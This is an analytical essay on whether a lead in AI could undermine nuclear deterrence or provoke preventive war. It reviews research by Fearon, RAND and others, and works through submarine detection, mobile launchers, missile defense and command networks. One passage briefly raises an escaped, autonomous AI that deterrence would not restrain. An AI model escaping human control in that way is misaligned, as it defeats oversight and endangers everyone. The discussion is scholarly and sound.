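Fearon reasons about economic growth in the same way. Before nuclear weapons, a richer state could usually build a larger army and use it to conquer a poorer one. Even if AI made a state's economy many times larger, that wouldn't let it occupy a nuclear-armed country, which could destroy the invader's cities in response. New ways of hurting a rival's population from a distance would add little to what nuclear weapons can already do. Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival getting AGI first doesn't justify an all-out race or an attack on the rival's program. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argue that even a massive lead in AI would not let a state fully impose its will on a rival that could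 still retaliate.

In Goldstein and Salib's account (*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, 2025), a nuclear-armed state that lost the AI race would be safe at home but much weaker abroad. They observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes were too low for an American nuclear threat to be credible. If the United States lost the race, they argue, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The winner might also fight proxy wars more freely, and the loser may face economic and political pressure that nuclear weapons do little to stop.

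### What Fearon concedes

If AI made today's nuclear forces easier to destroy, governments would expand or change them, and Fearon grants that this arms race could be dangerous as well as expensive. Goldstein and Salib mention that a frightened government might give more people the authority to launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Either measure would make retaliation more certain and an accidental launch more likely.

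Mutual fear could also lead to a nuclear first strike in a crisis. Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a first strike in calm conditions, even if AI makes one more likely to succeed. But in an intense crisis or the first days of a war, each side might come to believe that the other was about to strike and that it should strike first. Anything that makes a first strike look more promising makes this fear worse. He also thinks rapid progress toward AGI could be more destabilizing than slow progress, because governments might panic.

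The largest gap in Fearon's argument concerns AI systems that act on their own, on which he writes that he has no considered view. RAND researchers list these among the hard security problems that AGI could bring. Nuclear deterrence works on governments that have cities to lose, so a secure second strike offers no obvious protection against the escaped AI that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. A state that accepted everything Fearon says about conquest might still want to stop a rival's reckless AI project.

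### States that kept competing

The main objection to the theory of the nuclear revolution is historical. Two books from 2020 argue that Cold War governments competed for nuclear advantage as if the theory were false. *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (Lieber and Press, 2020) notes that nuclear weapons were supposed to let states end their arms races, scale back their alliances and stop struggling over strategic territory, but the great powers did none of these things.

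In Avey's summary, Lieber and Press think nuclear-armed states had good reasons to keep competing. A force that could survive any conceivable attack is hard to build, and better sensors, more accurate missiles and AI can make a safe force vulnerable again. A small arsenal may deter attack in peacetime but invite one during a war, when the enemy badly wants to remove the danger. Even a secure arsenal may not deter a conventional invasion, so states still want strong armies and useful allies.

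Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed*, the subject of the roundtable, examines American decisions from 1969 to 1979, when both superpowers had more than enough weapons to destroy each other. Green reviewed about 20,000 pages of archival documents. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all supported weapons that could destroy Soviet nuclear forces. They also used arms control to cap the number of weapons, where the Soviet Union was strong, while leaving room to compete in technology, where the United States was ahead. A former senior intelligence official told Green and a co-author that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine then at sea.

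Green argues that a state can benefit from nuclear competition without being able to disarm its rival. It only has to make the rival unsure whether enough of its own weapons would survive an attack. A rival with such doubts may start fewer crises and spend more on protecting its missiles, and the leading state's allies may feel safer. Likewise, a lead in AI that never allowed a disarming strike could still bring some of these benefits, so a government would have a rational reason to dislike falling behind.

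### Competition without war

Defenders of the theory used to answer that states had made mistakes, usually because military services wanted weapons that served no sensible purpose. Green found little evidence for this in the archives. In the documents he studied, civilian leaders chose to compete because they thought it served the country's interests. Glaser, replying in the Talmadge and colleagues roundtable, accepts that military interests are at best an incomplete explanation. He still thinks Green underrates them, because presidents believed they needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to get arms treaties through the Senate.

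Glaser's better point is that the reasoning in the documents is weak. Officials praised new weapons because they could hit more Soviet missiles or because America was good at building them. They seldom asked how much damage the United States would still suffer in a war, or how the Soviet Union would respond. If they had a careful theory of how partial superiority would help, they rarely wrote it down. Green's documents are therefore better evidence that leaders wanted an advantage than that the advantage was worth having.

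Glaser, who helped develop the theory, also concedes with some reluctance that it overstated how consistently a superpower could be sure of its ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union sometimes had reason to doubt its own. But Green agrees that mutual assured destruction lasted throughout the Cold War. Soviet leaders modernized their submarines and put some missiles on mobile launchers. Glaser argues that a modest American ability to limit the damage would have been worth little, because the remaining damage would still have far outweighed anything the two countries were disputing.

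Under Glaser's version of the theory, governments still need to keep several kinds of nuclear forces and respond when a rival threatens them. By the same reasoning, a country losing the AI race should spend heavily on ensuring that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, and leave its rival's data centers alone.

Fiona Cunningham suggests the United States may be the exception. For decades China kept a small force meant only for retaliation and did not try to match either superpower, and she thinks a book about its strategy might be called *The Revolution that Succeeded*. Green admits he can't explain Cold War China. Since Cunningham wrote in 2021, China's rapid buildup has made it a weaker example. China still fits the theory if Zhang is right that its leaders mainly fear a disarming strike, because building what a state needs to retaliate is consistent with the theory.

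The defenders' strongest evidence is that major war between nuclear powers has become less likely, which even their critics accept. Avey reviews four recent books against the theory, including Green's and Lieber and Press's, and finds that all of them concede this point. He explains that states can compete intensely in peacetime because their leaders have little idea how their own forces might drag them into a nuclear war. As war approaches, leaders discover these dangers and pull back. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders kept discovering unexpected effects of their own orders, and an American spy plane strayed into Soviet territory at an especially dangerous moment.

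The main exception is the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan. Avey cites research that found little danger of accidental escalation there, partly because of where the fighting took place. India also avoided widening the war, probably partly because it feared nuclear use.

This explanation is less reassuring about sabotage than about open war. Leaders hold back when they see they are close to fighting a nuclear power, but Avey notes that they sometimes think they can frustrate a rival without a direct clash. A government that damaged a rival's data center with a cyberattack might believe it was still competing peacefully until the rival retaliated.

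### Being safe and feeling safe

Falling behind in AI could be tolerable even if leaders did not think so. Fearon mainly argues that it would actually be tolerable, because a nuclear-armed loser could still prevent its own conquest. The Cold War is better evidence about how leaders feel. American and Soviet leaders with large nuclear arsenals did not feel safe enough to stop the arms race, but they were too afraid of nuclear war to fight each other.

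In the starting case of the earlier inequality for the decision to strike, leaders would accept up to a 10 percent risk of nuclear war to avoid a loss of 60, on a scale where nuclear war counts as a loss of 100. Now suppose that a secure second strike reduces the actual loss to 10. With the same odds as before, the expected benefit of striking is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2, which only just offsets the strike's other downsides, so no added risk of nuclear war is worth taking. A leader who still believed the loss was 60 would still accept up to a 10 percent risk.

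Karl Mueller of RAND argues in another chapter of the Perry World House volume that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close AGI really is. The Cold War offers little guidance about leaders who believe they are about to lose their deterrent altogether. New missiles and submarines took years to build, so a superpower that feared for its forces usually had time to protect them. A government that expected its rival to have superintelligence within months might not think it had that time.

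## The case that leaders' beliefs decide, and that war is unlikely

Two governments could respond in opposite ways to the same rival's lead in AI, because one thinks it is about to lose everything and the other thinks it will catch up within a year. Several researchers at RAND base a third view on this. They accept that fear of decline can lead to war, but they think a leader would have to hold several strong beliefs about AI at once before attacking a nuclear-armed rival, and that leaders probably won't hold them all.

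### What a leader would have to believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued, leaving aside whether AGI is technically close. In their framework, the pressure to attack depends on four variables. The table gives examples of beliefs about each variable that could push a leader toward or away from an attack.

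| Variable | Belief that favors attack | Belief that favors waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | It will be large, sudden and permanent | It will be gradual, and we can catch up |
| Effectiveness of an attack | It would stop the rival's program | The rival would rebuild within months |
| Cost of an attack | The fighting would stay limited | It could end in nuclear war |
| Inevitability of conflict | The rival will attack us or make extreme demands once it is stronger | We could live with a stronger rival |

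The first three variables correspond roughly to terms in the earlier inequality for the decision to strike. The fourth explains why some declining states don't fight even when they foresee their decline. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900, partly because British leaders did not expect the Americans to use their new strength against Britain's most important interests.

In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes a later version of the paper, which concludes that attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state has time to respond and less reason to fear staying behind permanently.

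Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and their variables suggest why. Even a leader who is terrified of a rival's AGI has no reason to attack unless force would stop it without starting a general war as disastrous as losing the AGI race. Avoiding such a war is very hard when the rival has nuclear weapons. If a leader had a 30 percent chance of holding each of the four beliefs that favor attack, and the beliefs were independent, the chance of holding all four would be less than 1 percent.

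The beliefs are probably not independent. A leader who thinks AGI will be decisive may also be quicker to see the rival as hostile, and may want to believe the generals who promise that a strike will work. This would make the dangerous combination more likely than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests. A low probability is also less comforting when the possible result is nuclear war, and the risk accumulates. A 1 percent chance each year adds up to nearly 10 percent over a decade.

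Burdette, Karl Mueller and two RAND colleagues took a similar position in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. In its summary, RAND tells readers not to worry too much about such a war.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Most writing about MAIM describes a trailing state, usually China, attacking to stop the leader from getting AGI first. But Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios for preventive action and concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of their paper, keeps this finding.

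Their variables suggest some reasons. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly must rely on forecasts about a system that doesn't exist yet. The state with AGI might also use it to plan an attack, break into the rival's networks or defend itself against retaliation, so attacking could look more effective and less dangerous. The trailing state would be attacking a stronger opponent and might still hope to finish its own system.

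This finding makes the country leading in AI a possible attacker. At present that country is the United States, whose president might consider attacking after gaining an AGI monopoly and learning that China would have AGI within months. But the United States would have peaceful ways to stay ahead, such as using AGI to speed up its own research. If China were only four to nine months behind, the United States would also have very little time to turn AGI into military power that made an attack safe. Mueller, in his Perry World House chapter, assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely.

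The United States also set a precedent for letting a monopoly end. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet program, although some prominent people argued that it should. The finding is that one kind of attack is more likely than the other, but both could be very unlikely.

### Following close behind

A trailing state may not want to stop the leader. Mueller suggests that China could be a "fast follower", content to let American companies reach AGI first because it expects to be better at using the technology. Attacking those companies would then be counterproductive, since it would damage the research China hoped to copy. Spying would make much more sense. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that a private company had built.

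The finished model may be the easiest thing to copy. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, which are numbers stored in computer files, so someone who steals the files can run the model without repeating the training. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney judged in April 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, though major advances in AI-assisted hacking or cyberdefense could change this. Theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

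They give two other reasons to doubt that the loser would be helpless. AI capabilities may keep improving without a sudden jump, as they had since 2022, so that no country gets very far ahead. And a loser that protected its nuclear deterrent well would still have it.

A stolen model is of limited use, though, because the thief still needs enough chips to run it and the model may be out of date within months. Defenders of MAIM also argue that even a short lag could be decisive if AI systems took over AI research. One of them, in a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that stealing a model could itself count as mild sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

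If theft and copying help keep a trailing state calm, better security has a drawback. A Chinese government that could no longer stay close behind in AI would lose one of its peaceful alternatives to attack. American companies still have strong reasons to protect their models, including the danger that terrorists or criminals might get them.

### Wanting to attack and deciding to

Mueller argues that the AI race can lead to war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence fails. He thinks discussions of AI and war focus on the motive and neglect deterrence, which has a good record. Governments have always had plenty of enemies, yet wars between states are rare, particularly since 1945. Leaders tend not to take large risks knowingly, and Mueller sees no clear reason why AI would make them more willing to, unless they believed it had made the world much more dangerous.

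He thinks major wars usually start because clever people with fairly good information make bad decisions. He also thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel something like the desperation that led Japan to attack the United States in 1941.

Another obstacle, according to Wildeford and Delaney, is that governments treat training an AI model as normal business and a missile attack on a data center as an outrage. To order such an attack, leaders would need to be very confident that a rival's model was about to give the rival control over them. Finding superintelligence plausible in theory wouldn't be enough. Even a Chinese leader who was confident of this might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

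These arguments are much stronger for open war than for sabotage. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest attacks to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be. A small cyberattack may seem easy and safe, especially if the attacker hopes to stay anonymous. Because small conflicts can grow, he considers deterring minor sabotage important to preventing a major war.

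### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller turn this view into a policy for the United States. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In their view, the government's priority should be to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route the technology takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as it can. They don't propose a way to win the race or a limit on how fast AI develops.

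The strategy draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Making the American AI sector more resilient would lower an attacker's chance of success, and preparing to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons would make falling behind less frightening. Burdette and Demelash similarly recommend that, if AGI requires enormous computing facilities, data centers be dispersed, hardened and redundant so that development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites.

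Most of these measures don't threaten anyone. A spare data center gives its owner little extra ability to attack, so a rival has less reason to respond with weapons of its own. But the money has to be spent long before anyone knows whether the protection was necessary, and Mueller warns that private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. Protecting most of the sector could also achieve little if an attacker chose the part that remained exposed.

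In an essay for Geopolitics of AGI, Michael Mazarr proposes a related plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-enabled terrorism, cyberattacks and accidents. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone.

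Resilience and reassurance can conflict. Moving AI work to concealed sites protects it, but a rival that can no longer see the work may assume the worst. Mueller notes that a country can't both make its AI program as safe as possible and leave it exposed to reassure others. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy also suits a leader who fears an attack better than one who fears permanent defeat. An American president who believed China was about to gain a lasting advantage would take little comfort in well-protected American data centers.

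### How talk of a race could add to the danger

If leaders' beliefs determine the risk of war, describing AI development as a race may affect that risk. A race has a finish line and a winner. Leaders who think of AI this way may assume that the country in second place gets nothing, which raises the loss they expect. They may also assume there is a deadline, which leaves less time to check intelligence, negotiate or catch up. And they may also see restraint as defeat. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents could portray an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat as weak and giving in to blackmail.

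Chinese officials who hear Americans talk about winning may conclude that a stronger United States would be hostile, which makes conflict seem harder to avoid. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach to AI competition risks triggering a conflict with China.

The earlier inequality shows how the effects combine. Suppose a leader thinks a strike has a 40 percent chance of working and that falling behind has a 10 percent chance of being decisive, with a loss of 40 on the scale where nuclear war is 100. The expected benefit of striking is 1.6, which is less than the 2 the leader expects to lose in other ways by striking. Now suppose that years of talk of a race raise the chance that falling behind is decisive to 30 percent and the loss to 60. The expected benefit rises to 7.2, and the leader would accept a nuclear risk of about 5 percent.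 If only the loss had risen, the leader would accept a risk of just 0.4 percent.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Countries are more likely to choose the faster pace when they think the benefits of being first exceed the risks. This supports the claim that leaders' beliefs decide, but only for racing, because the model doesn't include a decision to attack.

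Rendall and colleagues say that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, although China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They cite a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, which treats technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the "AI race". According to Mueller, such people might spread the narrative because companies that want investment have good reason to exaggerate what AGI will do, and because the government has a relatively small voice in the discussion.

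No published survey or experiment appears to test whether race framing makes political or military leaders more willing to attack a rival. The closest evidence is a policy exercise that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. In six sessions, participants advised an American president during an imagined crisis. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had already reached AGI.

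Participants who believed that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it. This fits the view that beliefs drive decisions, but the participants already held these beliefs, and those who distrusted China to begin with may have been more inclined both to see a race and to favor tough measures. Leaders may likewise talk about a race because they are already afraid, or because doing so helps them get money from a legislature.

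A better test would randomly split officials into two groups, give both the same facts, and describe the situation as a race to only one of them. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders and others, so this should be feasible.

Mueller advises the country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. Clark points out that AI experts may make a preventive attack more likely if they explain to officials how powerful AGI could be, but that not telling them seems crazy. Mueller's advice is sensible as a warning against exaggeration, but if AGI really would be decisive, playing it down would only ensure that leaders found out during a crisis.

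### How quickly beliefs could change

The main objection to this view is that leaders' beliefs today may be a poor guide to what they will believe after a breakthrough. Mazarr is calm because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to improve some fields long before others. He thinks neither government would face a single moment when it had to act or lose. But he accepts that this could change if one profound threshold did appear and forced a government to confront strategic defeat.

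A simple calculation shows how quickly a leader's beliefs could change. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that falling behind would be decisive. The rival then demonstrates an AI system that improves itself without human help, and the leader's advisers judge that such a demonstration is ten times as likely if falling behind would be decisive as if it wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the leader should now put the chance at about 34 percent. Suppose also that a strike has a 40 percent chance of working and that, on a scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100, a decisive defeat is a loss of 60 and the strike's other losses are 2. The leader would now accept a nuclear risk of about 6 percent, but before the demonstration would not have struck even with no risk of nuclear war.

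RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) makes a similar point about policy, warning that some ideas that look unnecessary today will seem urgent in hindsight. Two contributors to the Perry World House volume disagree about whether a fast breakthrough would be worse than a slow one. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is a long, ambiguous approach to AGI, when each government has to guess what the other can do. She argues that faster and more open progress could give both a clearer idea of where they stand. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security, and a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Kreps's argument works only if what governments learn reassures them.

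A breakthrough wouldn't lead straight to an attack. Uncertainty about AGI can make preventive action more tempting, but as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes, it can also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or how close the danger is. In an exercise that Predd and colleagues ran, participants wanted the government to find out quickly whether AGI really gave its owner a durable advantage. Some favored a more aggressive response, but that would have meant bypassing the usual government procedures that give doubtful officials time to object.

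## Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival

A country can tolerate losing the AI race only if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A rival with much better AI might remove that ability by finding the country's missile submarines, tracking its mobile launchers, shooting down the missiles that survive a first strike, or breaking into the systems that carry the order to fire.

Fearon doubts that any country could use an AI lead to disarm a nuclear rival. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in their March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, also think nuclear deterrence will probably survive, though they are less sure what would happen if AI improved very suddenly. Pimpale is more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he expects AI to make military hardware so cheap by the mid-2030s that a country with a large AI lead could realistically attempt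 a disarming strike.

### How close to perfect an attack must be

Suppose a country's nuclear forces consist of 150 targets, and an attacker has a 97 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 150 is 0.97^150, or about 1 percent.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that none of 150 survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
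| 97% | 1% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 86% | 0.15 |
| 99.99% | 98.5% | 0.015 |

An attacker who wanted to be 99 percent sure of destroying every target would need a miss rate of no more than about one in 15,000. No military could know beforehand that it was that good, because it couldn't rehearse the attack. But the table also supports Pimpale's concern, since a small improvement in the success rate against each target, from 97 to 99.9 percent, turns an almost certain failure into a probable success.

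The weakest assumption here is independence, because one breach of a command network could stop many weapons from firing at once. If the attacker had a 20 percent chance of a breach that disabled everything, its chance of facing no retaliation would rise from 1 percent to about 21 percent, even if it did no better against the individual targets.

The attacker's mistakes can also share a cause. If an AI system has learned to recognize launchers by the wrong feature, one kind of camouflage might hide all of them. An attacker who calculates an 86 percent chance of success but overlooks a 10 percent chance of such a blind spot has only about a 77 percent chance.

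Analysts disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy explains that most academics think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest would still devastate the United States. The US government has long taken a different view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. This might persuade a president who believed that nuclear war was about to start anyway, but it is a much weaker reason to start one.

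### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them. They are also extremely quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had detected the other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals that mean little separately. A submarine makes some sound, its steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and its wake may leave traces on the surface that satellite radar can pick up. Pimpale thinks large satellite networks could occasionally find submarines and underwater drones could then follow them. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the similar possibility of a "transparent ocean".

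The magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector ten times as sensitive can detect the submarine only about twice as far away. Two hours after a satellite spots a submarine moving at 10 kilometers an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometers. Following it continuously would take enormous numbers of drones, and Winter-Levy points out that most of today's drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position.

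The defender can respond by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its boats in home waters that its own forces patrol. Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

A forecast like this depends on how fast research moves. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040. Before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines went on its first deployment, submarine detection would be 50 years beyond where planners expected it to be when that boat retired.

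Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't predict dates. They note, for example, that AI is starting to help the search for higher-temperature superconductors, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, but that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. A century of scientific progress also doesn't bring equipment forward by a century, and some of the discoveries would probably help submarines hide. The scenario is still a serious problem for navies, because they have to choose a submarine's design decades before they know what it will have to hide from.

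### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to search them for the trucks. An attacker wouldn't need a truck's exact position. Most public studies assume that it would bombard the surrounding area with nuclear warheads, so AI could make an attack feasible just by narrowing down where the truck might be.

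Lalwani emphasizes that the defenses are cheap. A country can hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels, move them under cloud cover or build decoys, all without advanced AI. If a country with 100 launchers adds 400 decoys that look real to the attacker, an attacker who sends two warheads at each possible launcher needs 1,000 warheads instead of 200. That is more than half of the warheads the United States has deployed.

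These defenses help only if the launchers have left their bases. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China keep most of these launchers in garrisons in peacetime. A surprise attack could hit them there without any tracking, and most bombers and many submarines would also be at known bases. Pimpale therefore thinks a strike without warning is the most feasible kind. Leaders would also find it the hardest to justify, since they would be starting a nuclear war in peacetime.

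In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, RAND researcher Edward Geist raises a more fundamental objection to the idea that AI could locate everything. Lin (2025) explains the objection in a review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Geist first argues that sensor data may be wrong, sometimes because an enemy has planted it. To decide which data to ignore, a computer needs a theory of how the enemy is deceiving it. More data can't fully settle whether that theory is right, because the enemy may have planted the new data too.

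His second point comes from the mathematics of computation. Suppose sensors detect 100 vehicles, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are about 10³⁰ possible combinations. If a computer can classify each vehicle separately, it has only 100 classifications to make. But if how it classifies one vehicle affects how it should classify the others, it may have to compare whole combinations, and each additional vehicle doubles their number. A computer a thousand times faster could then handle only about ten more vehicles in the same time.

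Lin explains that this second result applies to the worst case. Real situations may be easier, and computers can often find an approximate answer quickly. Winter-Levy does not claim that the problem would defeat very advanced AI.

Geist's argument about deception is stronger, because the attacker has to find every launcher. The defender also knows its own forces and can test decoys against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess what the decoys are. Geist therefore expects AI to help the hiding side more than the searching side.

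### Stopping the missiles that survive

An attacker with good missile defenses might still block retaliation if it misses some targets. If each of the 150 targets holds one warhead and the attacker has a 97 percent chance of destroying each target, the chance that no warhead gets through is about 1 percent without defenses. Defenses that stop 90 percent of the surviving warheads raise it to about 64 percent. But a single surviving submarine could overcome these defenses because it carries so many warheads. If one with 80 warheads escaped, about eight would get through.

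Today's American defenses are far weaker. By Pimpale's count, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting. Firing four at each warhead would give about a 96 percent chance of stopping it, but the United States would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent.

Interceptors also have trouble identifying their targets. Missiles can release light decoys along with their warheads in space, where there is no air to slow the decoys. AI might learn to tell the two apart, but it would need good data on decoys, and Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide that data or distort their missile tests.

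Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defense project, would add interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release decoys. The administration has estimated that building it would take three years. Winter-Levy says a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

Pimpale thinks AI could change these economics by doing most of the design, management and regulatory work. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always build missiles faster than the defender can afford to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage.

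His example matches one interceptor against each missile, which is unrealistic for interceptors in orbit because only a few are close enough to a launch site at any moment. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, puts the number of orbiting interceptors needed to reliably stop one North Korean missile at more than 1,600, and many times that for a faster modern one. At $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. The same interceptors could also cover other parts of the world, but that doesn't help against many missiles launched together from one area.

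Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. By the essay's figure, these could stop at most about 60 missiles launched from one place at the same time. China has built about 320 silos in three fields, so the system probably couldn't stop everything China could launch. It might stop the few missiles left after a first strike, which is the purpose Pimpale gives it.

China could respond to missile defenses with more missiles, better decoys or rockets that finish burning sooner. It could also deliver weapons by another route. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would pass underneath any missile defense.

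### Interfering with command systems

A surviving missile is useless if nobody can order its crew to fire. AI-assisted hackers might disable a rival's early-warning system or block its orders. Winter-Levy thinks AI is most likely to make a difference here, but that this is also the hardest part to assess because governments keep their weaknesses secret.

For the same reason, an attacker would have little idea whether the attack would work. It couldn't test its software on the real network without appearing to start a war, and any simulation it built would be only as accurate as its spies' knowledge of that network. The attacker would also need to stay hidden inside the network, perhaps for months, and discovery could cause a crisis.

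Nuclear states protect themselves with duplication. The US command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and ground stations. Some states have command bunkers about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for the commander if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

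A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. But even a delay could be dangerous if it gave the attacker time to destroy launchers or silos. Pimpale thinks that outright hacking of a warning system is unlikely, but that AI could find weaknesses that let an attacker confuse it or make its operators doubt what they see. AI could also strengthen the defense, as Rendall and colleagues note, and nobody knows which side would gain more.

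### From ideas to deployed hardware

Any route that depends on new satellites, drones or interceptors requires building and testing them in large numbers first. Pimpale's argument depends on AI making this roughly ten times cheaper. His evidence is the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration.

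If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut the cost of making and launching the rockets by at least two-thirds. Pimpale gives reasons to think it could achieve part of that cut. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 but contains only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Military equipment also involves a lot of paperwork that AI could do. Still, his figures are better evidence for a two- or threefold reduction than for a tenfold one.

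Development time is harder to cut than cost. Suppose a new system normally takes ten years, including four for physical tests and construction. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the system would still take four years. Pimpale accepts that experiments would become the bottleneck and estimates that a country could disarm its rivals two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead.

That is much longer than the four to nine months by which the United States now leads China. If the gap stayed that small, China would have equally good AI long before the United States had finished building. A disarming strike becomes plausible only if the lead grows, perhaps because AI systems speed up AI research, or if the rival is slow to respond.

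Winter-Levy frames this as a race between turning AI progress into a military advantage and the threatened states' efforts to adapt. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt in the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and the US Navy became very good at following them. The American advantage lasted for years, though he thinks it was never enough for a disarming strike.

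The routes also differ in how much warning they would give. A rival could see thousands of new satellites or interceptors going up and start preparing, but it might see nothing if the United States used better AI to analyze the images and signals it already collects. Tracking launchers and attacking command networks could therefore become possible with little warning, while effective missile defense almost certainly could not. But to use a capability that emerged this way, a president would have to trust a secret and untested system. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons, let alone attack on that basis.

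### American, Russian and Chinese forces

A breakthrough in finding submarines would hurt the United States more than any other advance. American land-based missiles are all in fixed silos, partly because voters would not want nuclear weapons driven past their homes. But American submarines have direct access to two oceans and don't have to pass through narrow waters, as Soviet ones did. China would also struggle to exploit a breakthrough. It has only about 620 warheads to cover American silos, bases and large areas of ocean, so even with the best AI, it would first have to build many more.

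Russia has a large and varied force of silos, mobile launchers and submarines, but no AI industry that could keep up. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that Russia's nuclear weapons would only give it time, which it couldn't use to build better defenses. This seems too pessimistic, because many of the best countermeasures are simple and Pimpale expects Russia to have open AI models a few years behind the best, so its position would probably get worse slowly.

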